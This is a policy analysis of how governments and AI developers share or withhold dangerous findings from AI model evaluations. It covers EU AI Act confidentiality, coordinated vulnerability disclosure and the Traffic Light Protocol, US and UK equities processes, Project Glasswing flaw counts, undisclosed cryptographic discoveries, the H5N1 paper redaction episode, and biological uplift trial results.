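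Under the EU AI Act, the Commission and member states can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. AISI and Japan's institute are not regulators, so the wording may exclude them even if their governments signed such an agreement. A finding reported to the Commission under the Act is therefore unlikely to be shared much further, except as a general warning.

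Washington still has several ways to limit what the AI Office learns. The Act covers models on the European market but not those still in development. It probably also excludes models offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was. The Act entitles the AI Office to a company's own documents and tests, but not to the NSA's findings. An American company could not lawfully share a classified government result that it held.

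The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly lets developers redact information when national security law requires it. Developers that sign the code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on each high-risk model by the time they launch it, with no other redactions. That is better than most governments get. But the home state writes the national security law, so the US government could increase the redactions by classifying more information.

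The EU has the most power to obtain information after a model has gone on sale, when the United States has the least interest in secrecy. A government that needs warning before then still has to ask the developer, which may have to ask the US government first.

### The directors' letter of 29 November

AISI's directors also wrote to Burnham about where AI is heading (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages to the parliamentary committee on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In one passage, the directors write that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, but that how far it will go is highly uncertain. In the other, they say they believe, again with great uncertainty, that AI's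 abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes a third passage, on the "significant limitations" of current safety techniques. None of the three passages is about access to models or sharing results, although the dispute with Washington had ended only seven weeks earlier.

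The letter also shows how a warning changes on its way to the public. According to The Straits Times, AISI said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, Burnham says those words himself, commenting on a passage he had just read in which the directors stress their uncertainty. A foreign official who read only the news story would think Britain's testers had made a firmer judgement than the one in that passage.

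Burnham then proposed four principles for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Under the two that concern sharing, developers should tell governments and the public what they know about risks, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about the company's safety work. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

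If developers reported directly to several governments, other countries would depend less on what the home state chose to pass on. However, President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and the G20 works by consensus. Placing experts from countries such as Britain or Canada inside the companies would also require his government's cooperation, because most of the laboratories are in the United States and the directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals, even those who worked for the company.

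## Cyber findings and the rules for disclosing software flaws

The home state can keep foreign testers away from a model but has much less control over what happens when someone finds a flaw in software used worldwide. Security researchers agreed years ago on whom to tell about such a flaw and when, and most never consult a government.

A cyber evaluation can produce a score for the model's skill, such as the share of tasks it completes, and it can also uncover flaws in real software. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks produced mainly scores. When testers point a model at current software, it shows its skill by finding previously unknown flaws, so they end up with both a score and dangerous, secret information about those flaws.

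A software flaw found during an evaluation should be reported to the software's maker, while a foreign government mainly needs the evaluation score. If the maker issues an update, users in every country can install it without any agreement between governments.

However, the flaw is often the best evidence for the score. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what models can do, because the company can't describe most of what its model found until users are safe. Until then, it publishes totals and a few examples of flaws that have been fixed. A government that insists on seeing the full evidence may have to wait three months for it.

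### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker of a flaw privately and publishing only once a fix exists or a deadline passes. For a flaw that a model finds in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, Anthropic's procedure runs as follows:

1. Staff at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduce the flaw and judge its severity again, because some of the model's reports are wrong.
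2. They check whether a fix already exists, then write a private report to the maintainers.
3. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a fix and release it as an update.
4. Anthropic publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after the fix if that comes sooner.

Without a deadline, a software maker could leave its users exposed indefinitely while the finder kept quiet. The 45 days give users time to install the update. The update also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. When many makers use the same faulty code, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and settle on one publication date.

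Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so create a convincing fake bank website. After the maintainers fixed the flaw and it received a public reference number, Anthropic described it in outline and promised a full analysis later. Any government could therefore learn of the danger and the fix at the same time.

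### The Traffic Light Protocol

Defenders often need to tell people besides the software's maker about a flaw before a fix is ready. For this they use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may read the report |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
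| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as security teams across a sector |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If British testers found a flaw in a hospital scanner, they could send the maker a full report marked RED and warn the health service's security team under AMBER. Hospitals might get a GREEN notice with instructions to disconnect the scanners from the internet. Once the maker had issued a fix, the testers could release a CLEAR version.

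Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a recipient who wants to pass a report further than its label allows has to ask the sender, much as under originator control. But the labels need no clearances, registries or treaty, so a hospital in Kenya can receive an AMBER report by email. They also have no legal force, and someone who ignores a label risks little more than losing later reports. The protocol is therefore a reasonable way to keep a secret for a few weeks, but a poor way to keep one for years.

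The labels also don't restrict how a recipient uses the information. A government that receives a RED report on an unrepaired flaw could obey the label and still give the flaw to its own hackers.

### How the United States decides whether to tell

Some governments use an equities process to choose between having a flaw fixed and keeping it for spying, policing or war. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the American one, which favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. It works like this:

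1. An agency that learns of a new and publicly unknown flaw submits it to an office at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold.
2. The office alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to reply.
3. If any of them object, specialists from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for agreement.
4. The Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it has to. An agency that disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council.
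5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again each year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The CIA, the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence have obvious uses for secret flaws. The departments of Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security and the White House budget office have more reason to want them fixed.

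Board members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, how much damage it could do and whether a fix is possible. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. They also consider how American companies and foreign relations would suffer if the world learned that Washington had known about the flaw. The board therefore considers allied countries mainly in terms of whether their governments would be angry, and no member represents foreign users of the software, such as German or Japanese hospitals.

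An agency can keep a flaw from the board if an agreement with a foreign or private partner restricts disclosure, or if a sensitive operation depends on the flaw. The agency then reports the flaw to the board's chair, under rules in a classified annex. An AI company that told the NSA about a flaw under a confidentiality agreement could unintentionally help the agency avoid the board's review.

Little is known about the results of the disclosure process. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) relays a claim that the NSA has disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it found. That figure doesn't distinguish trivial flaws from disastrous ones or show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which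 had come up for review in earlier years. It did not publish the number withheld.

The best-known case of a government withholding a software flaw led to harm in an allied country. The NSA had an exploit for Windows called EternalBlue, which it used for more than five years, according to the *Washington Post*. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that the exploit had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack, which used EternalBlue, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, where many computers still lacked the update.

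### The British process

GCHQ published its own procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws in 2018. According to Tech Monitor, the procedure involves a technical panel of specialists from across the intelligence community, an Equity Board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive. GCHQ weighs the possible remedies, its own need for the flaw and the risk to defenders. It may keep a flaw secret only for a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office of the judge who oversees British surveillance powers. Officials review each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

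Britain's system differs from the American one mainly in who decides. The NCSC's chief executive, whose job is defence, normally has the final say, as SecurityWeek points out. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which collects intelligence, and in exceptional cases the chief executive can refer a decision upwards. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord objects that nearly all the decision-makers come from the intelligence community.

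Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, called it naive to think that a government should disclose everything. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argues that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for flaws and defenders would have less say over them. This is a fair point about influence inside government, but a foreign government has no say in either arrangement.

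In Britain, unlike in the United States, a judge's office outside the agencies checks the decisions. It began doing so at GCHQ's request and has been legally required to since 8 December 2022. Canada's signals agency, CSE, runs an equivalent process, which an independent agency and a committee of parliamentarians can review.

Some successes are public. The NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a serious flaw in older versions of Windows, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2019. But Lawfare, a site on national security law, notes that there is little data on how equities processes work.

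SecurityWeek reports that the British and American systems each exempt flaws that the other country shares, though the looser American wording provides only that they may be exempt. This prevents a partner's secrets from being disclosed against its wishes. It also means that the only full review may take place in the country that found the flaw, based on that country's interests. If the NSA chose not to disclose a flaw and passed it to GCHQ, British officials would not be obliged to consider how many British hospitals were exposed to it.

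### Reporting duties in Europe and China

An equities process covers what a government already knows. The European Union and China have both passed rules that make companies tell the state.

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The national team passes the information to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, though it may delay doing so on security grounds.

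The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw only once someone malicious has used it, so an AI model finding a flaw in a test doesn't trigger the duty. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter warning that even this limited rule would create a store of unpatched flaws, shared among many government bodies, that would attract hackers and tempt intelligence services.

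China goes much further. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products have had 48 hours to report any flaw they learn of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also forbid publishing details before a fix is ready or giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese AI company that found a flaw in Windows could therefore tell Microsoft but not AISI. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, after one of its engineers reported the Log4j flaw, one of the worst in years, to the software's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

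The evidence on what China does with the reports is circumstantial but fairly strong. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced reports from the ministry to partner bodies with ties to the Ministry of State Security, a spy agency. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule was a likely reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Other causes could explain the rise, and nobody has published a case in which a company's report led to an attack.

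The Chinese rule also affects disclosure outside China. A foreign company that sells products in China may have to comply, so a flaw that Anthropic reports to it privately could reach the Chinese government within two days, weeks before the flaw is fixed. The safest course is to tell as few companies as possible, but that is a problem when many companies use the same code and need to fix it.

### Project Glasswing

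On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave large software and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first members. By 22 May the project had about 50 members, and together with Anthropic they had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

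Large companies coped fairly well. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These companies were repairing their own code with paid staff and did not have to negotiate deadlines with anyone.

Open-source software was a different matter. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and published what had happened to the flaws by 22 May.

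| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked so far by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity and fixed 97 of the flaws, or about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic passed on some of the reported flaws unchecked because the maintainers asked for them.

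These figures make the model look slightly better, and the maintainers worse, than they should. About one in ten of the checked flaws was not real, and more than a third were either not real or less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic was still early in its 90-day window and expected many more fixes, and it may have missed some that maintainers did not announce. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

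Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the flaws already on its list to be real and serious. If maintainers fixed 750 a quarter, ten times the number they had fixed by May, they would need about 16 months to finish, even if nobody found another flaw.

The 90-day deadline assumes that a software maker who misses it has been slow. If hundreds of deadlines expire together because volunteers are exhausted, the finder can publish anyway, which tells attackers about flaws that are still unfixed. Or it can keep extending the deadlines, and then companies that really are slow will expect the same treatment. By 22 May, Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 serious flaws confirmed by outside security firms or, in a few cases, its own staff, though it said it wanted to send them as quickly as possible. The wait spares the maintainers some overload, but it leaves the flaws unfixed while other people's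 models are also improving.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes gradually shifting support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. This shift seems right. Governments could help without exchanging secrets by paying engineers to work on the shared code that their hospitals and power companies depend on, since a fix that one country paid for would also protect the others that use the code.

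The programme also gave governments a warning about capability that a score cannot give. A ministry can work out from the total, "more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month or so", that its own software needs far more frequent updates, and roughly how many. The total reveals nothing about any individual flaw.

### The published lattice results

Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, fit this system less well. Many companies build the same cryptographic method into their products, so a weakness in the method affects all of them and no single company can fix it.

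Disclosure still works when few people depend on the method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview helped find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and agreed with them on the release. The designers withdrew the scheme within 17 hours of the news coming out in July. HAWK was only a candidate for a standard, so users had nothing to repair.

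In November Anthropic had results on lattice cryptography, whose security depends on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. These results matter more because lattices are the basis of NIST's newest standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 16 November Anthropic gave the results to several outside specialists, and it also told the US government. It published them on 30 November, and the specialists published their own review the same day.

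The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the main result is less serious than it looks. Anthropic's model had found a quantum attack on some lattice problems. As the size of each component increases, the number of operations the attack needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected. However, NIST's standards keep that size fixed at 256 and add more components to gain security. Against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The group does expect the attack to improve.

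The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards and to use the highest security level that each application can support. It also asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each. Readers of AI evaluations need the same details, because a failed attempt is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into it.

Any government with mathematicians could check this finding, including those the United States doesn't trust. Publishing it was fairly safe because the attack is far from practical.

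### The discoveries that governments would not describe

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies warned in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and did not name the methods affected or describe the discoveries.

The NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance listed several cryptographic methods for operators to find and remove. Some of them are used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. None was approved for the sensitive networks in the first place, and the guidance didn't say that anyone had broken them.

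Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers, but he would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

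On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical and were there all along. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

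There are good reasons for this secrecy. The method is built into browsers, bank cards and factory equipment, so users can't fix a weakness in it with one update. Replacing it takes years, and publishing the attack first would help every hostile intelligence service with the computers to use it. The remedy, post-quantum cryptography, already exists, and a ministry in Tokyo or Nairobi that knew only the American verdict would still know to move to it faster. The Five Eyes' warning of June 2026 contained no such single remedy.

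But a ministry can't replace everything at once, and it doesn't know where to start. NIST (2026) asked organisations to give priority to high-risk systems but didn't name the methods at fault, so anyone planning the work has to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), by the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian, collects the public reactions. A former NSA official told everyone to calm down, but Cloudflare's chief executive advised assuming that the two main families of methods on today's web were both affected, and a respected programmer inferred a candidate from the list of methods that the NSA wanted removed.

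The inference from the NSA's list shows how much even careful advice can reveal. If the programmer guessed right, a rival intelligence service could have reached the same answer in an afternoon, and the secrecy by then mostly affected hospitals and small companies. If he guessed wrong, defenders may be hurrying to replace the wrong thing. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline.

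The NSA's double role makes the silence harder to trust. The agency both advises on protecting cryptography and breaks it, so outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting users during the move or a new source of intelligence. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to secret files could answer. An equities process exists to settle that conflict, but if the board considered these discoveries, it did so in private. In Britain, a flaw received from the NSA may be exempt from GCHQ's process.

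Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The Jerusalem Post's copy of the story, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for such work and give it a first look at any significant finding. On 8 December, the NSA disputed that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

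A "first look" would resemble the Chinese rule that Western governments have criticised, but the proposal covers only cryptography, Reuters could not establish whether it would be compulsory, and the United States at least has a published policy that favours disclosure. Still, in either country, a state that breaks codes or spies would learn of a flaw before the people at risk did. Foreign governments would have the same reason to suspect that the state was keeping the best flaws secret. In their joint statement, the two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

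### What evaluators can borrow

Coordinated disclosure works when the finder can tell someone able to remove the danger and the secrecy has a deadline. Software meets both conditions when a maker is responsible for fixing it. Cryptography only partly meets the first, because thousands of organisations have to act. On the second, the US government has so far set no public date for naming the affected methods.

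Deadlines would be easy to add. The United States could promise to name the methods to allied standards bodies by one date and to the public by another, and withhold the attacks until most important systems had moved off those methods. Officials could postpone either date, but they would have to give their allies a reason.

Governments could also copy the arrangement Anthropic used for its lattice results, in which a small panel of outside specialists had two weeks with the material and then published a judgement. For the secret discoveries, cryptographers from several allied countries could do the same work under clearance and publish only their advice, including which systems to replace first. Readers in countries outside the panel would have to trust it, but they would no longer be relying on a single code-breaking agency.

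The arrangement is hardest to extend to a model's general hacking skill. If testers find that a model can break into most small company networks, there is no maker to notify and no single update to wait for. The developer can strengthen the model's safeguards, but that helps only until someone releases a similar model without them. The other remedy is to advise a great many defenders, who need the advice before the model is on sale, whereas a report of a specific flaw needs to stay private until the flaw is fixed. An institute that finds both a general skill and specific flaws in one test should therefore separate the two findings on the first day, so that it can warn defenders before the flaws are fixed.

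## Redacting biological findings

No vendor can patch a dangerous biological method the way it could a software flaw, so the main tool is redaction, which means publishing the conclusion and withholding the method. Governments have tried this across borders on a large scale only once, with two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012, and they gave up within about four months.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent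 his to the British journal *Nature*.

The results could help laboratories recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but could also help someone make one. The US government sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In December 2011, on the board's advice, it asked the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out details that would let a reader repeat the work. The board's members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The advice was not binding, and the government had no authority over the journals.

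According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider the cuts if the full details would reach the flu researchers and surveillance laboratories that needed them, many of them abroad. The government therefore began to design a secure channel for sharing the details with vetted scientists.

### Why the channel was never built

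Officials had to decide who would store the details, which scientists could see them, how to punish anyone who passed them on, and how to send them abroad legally. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress, explains why the law made this hard. American export rules exempt "fundamental research", but work loses the exemption if the government insists on reviewing it for security before publication. Controlling one paper might therefore have restricted everyday conversation in the laboratory, because even explaining the work to a foreign student could then need an export licence.

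John Holdren, the White House science adviser, told a congressman in April 2012 that the government had never needed a system for restricting such results and that its reviews had found serious legal problems, according to Pandemic Information News (2012). Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sending out the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on."

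The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They concluded that specialists could work out what the editors had removed, and that the details could not stay confidential if they were sent to scattered laboratories.

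Secrecy also threatened a WHO framework, adopted in 2011, under which countries provide flu samples and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. A country that could not read the results of research on its samples might stop sending them. The group preferred full publication and called redaction "not viable" for these two papers, though it thought the world might need a restricted channel in future.

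The US board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and feared that the United States would seem to be keeping health information from other countries. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling".

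Before the vote, the board asked about the secure channel and learned that officials had not yet found a workable one. The members therefore had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details even from people who could use them to protect the public. The new evidence about the virus may have been enough to change their minds, but Berns's account suggests the lack of a workable channel mattered too. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, accepted the board's advice for the US government and noted that the Netherlands was still reviewing Fouchier's work under its own laws.

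### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law that allowed it. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, recalls that the government saw requiring an export licence as its only option. EU rules on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, cover listed pathogens and the technical knowledge needed to produce them. The government treated sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export from the EU.

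Fouchier at first resisted applying for an export licence. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later, according to Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. *Science* published the paper in June.

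The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the licence requirement. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. The EU rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain, but the judges read both exemptions narrowly. They held that showing how a flu virus can adapt to mammals was a practical goal, and that known methods had produced new results. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, holding that the lower court should not have heard the case because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing to gain.

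So no Dutch court has settled whether scientists need a licence to publish such work. Routinely requiring one would be a heavy burden, since European virologists estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens. In September 2012 the Dutch government told parliament that it had no policy for handling dual-use research when scientists applied for funds, did the work or published it.

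Export law could apply to AI evaluations in the same way. If a French institute got a model to write a production protocol for a listed pathogen and wanted to send the transcript to Singapore, the transcript might well count as controlled technology. On the Haarlem court's reasoning, the exemption for basic research would help little, since the test has a practical purpose. Charatsis notes that governments can make exports easier for lawful recipients in low-risk countries, for instance through general licences. France could use a similar arrangement to approve a partner institute in advance.

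### Preparing before a finding arrives

One restricted exchange worked. The Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to parliament, reports that ministers allowed details of Fouchier's research to be shared under licence at the WHO meeting, under strict conditions and with a small circle of health experts. The licence covered known people, one meeting and a clear purpose, whereas the American channel would have had to serve laboratories worldwide indefinitely. Officials began designing that channel only after the papers were awaiting publication.

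Governments that expect to redact AI findings should therefore agree on the named recipients, the licence, the place where people may read the material and the rules on passing it on before the first alarming result. They also need criteria for what to withhold. The board's November 2012 report offers four, which testers could adapt:

- the work could cause substantial harm;
- the danger is near-term;
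- countermeasures are missing or weak;
- misuse would need little further information and only readily available skills and materials.

The board did not require all four, since one very serious risk could be decisive, and it admitted that such judgements are partly subjective.

AI testers have an easier task than the flu researchers in one respect. Surveillance laboratories needed the details of the virus to know what to look for, but a health ministry doesn't need a protocol that a model wrote. Of the four levels of detail, it needs the verdict, the score and the caveats. Only institutes that want to check or repeat a test need the tasks and transcripts, so these could go to just the Network's ten members, or fewer.

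### What developers and institutes publish now

System cards, the reports developers publish with their models, give more numbers about biology than they used to. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports average scores of 25% without the model and 63% with it.

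Such small groups make the averages fragile. If one person in a group of nine scores 90% instead of 30%, the group's average rises by almost 7 points. Two other trials were larger:

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Written answers, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; neither gain was statistically significant |
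| Active Site, a nonprofit, summer 2025 | 153 novices | Practical work in a laboratory | About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet finished the full set of tasks |

The Active Site result suggests that a better plan on paper may not lead to success in the lab. But the study's participants used models from mid-2025, and written scores have risen since. *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which people without a model scored an average of 0.27 out of 1 and people with Mythos Preview scored 0.68. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

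Developers also compare models with experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work, Mythos Preview scored 57%. Specialists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own expertise, according to the paper on the test. AISI's trends report found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments.

Developers summarise this evidence in an overall judgment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the next threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous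 models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic considered the help that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 could give attackers "limited", with some uncertainty.

These publications leave out the participants' plans and the model's full answers. Detailed marking schemes are sensitive too, because a list of the steps that earn points is also a partial set of instructions. A foreign government can therefore learn how much a model helped, but it can't judge whether the graders rewarded the right things.

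### Verdicts from classified tests

Some tests reveal far less, even to the developer. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Specialists with security clearances question a model Anthropic provides and compare its answers with what they know from classified work. According to the Opus 4 system card, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

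The agency has a good reason to say so little. If it told Anthropic which answer had alarmed the testers, it would confirm that the answer was correct and so reveal a secret. But a company that hears only "too dangerous" doesn't know what to block. The agency therefore gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that distinguished harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

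Biology gets similar treatment in at least one Anthropic system card, where the section on testing for biological risk with CAISI fits on one page. Foreign governments are worse placed than the company to learn what a classified test found. If Japan asked Anthropic, the company could at most repeat the verdict, and it might need the US government's permission even for that. Japan would not know how long the specialists had spent testing the model.

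### Checking a redacted claim

Readers can't check a claim without its method, and the people making the claim often have a stake in it. Outsiders can examine only what the developer discloses. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found, for example, that the newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for Anthropic's higher threshold dated from May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5. Outsiders can spot ageing tests this way, but they can't tell whether a model's answers would have worked.

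As with the secret cryptographic discoveries, governments could answer the objection by letting cleared reviewers from other countries read the full material and publish only their judgement. The WHO meeting is a fair precedent. Its participants read both versions of the papers, disagreed with the American board and helped to change its mind, so foreign review can influence a decision. The meeting's weakness was its choice of reviewers. Dutch ministers complained that it had included no experts on security or weapons proliferation, while Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose papers were under review, took part.

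A panel for AI findings would need to include biologists and security specialists and exclude anyone from the developer. Its members should choose which transcripts to read, since a tester could otherwise show them only the convincing ones, and they should be able to question the model themselves. Britain, Canada and Australia could form such a panel fairly quickly because their officials can already exchange secrets. Kenya would need new agreements first, and China would have little reason to believe a panel of American allies.

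The panel could also publish how its members voted. The US board released its 12-to-6 vote and the minority's reasons, which showed other governments how uncertain the judgement was without revealing the method.

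## Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

In the bird flu case, officials had to decide what to withhold after the dangerous work was done. With yearly declarations, governments agree in advance on a list of facts that are safe to report, and report them every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. These declarations are a confidence-building measure, which states use to reduce suspicion, usually without inspection. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have exchanged them since 1987.

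### A ban without inspectors

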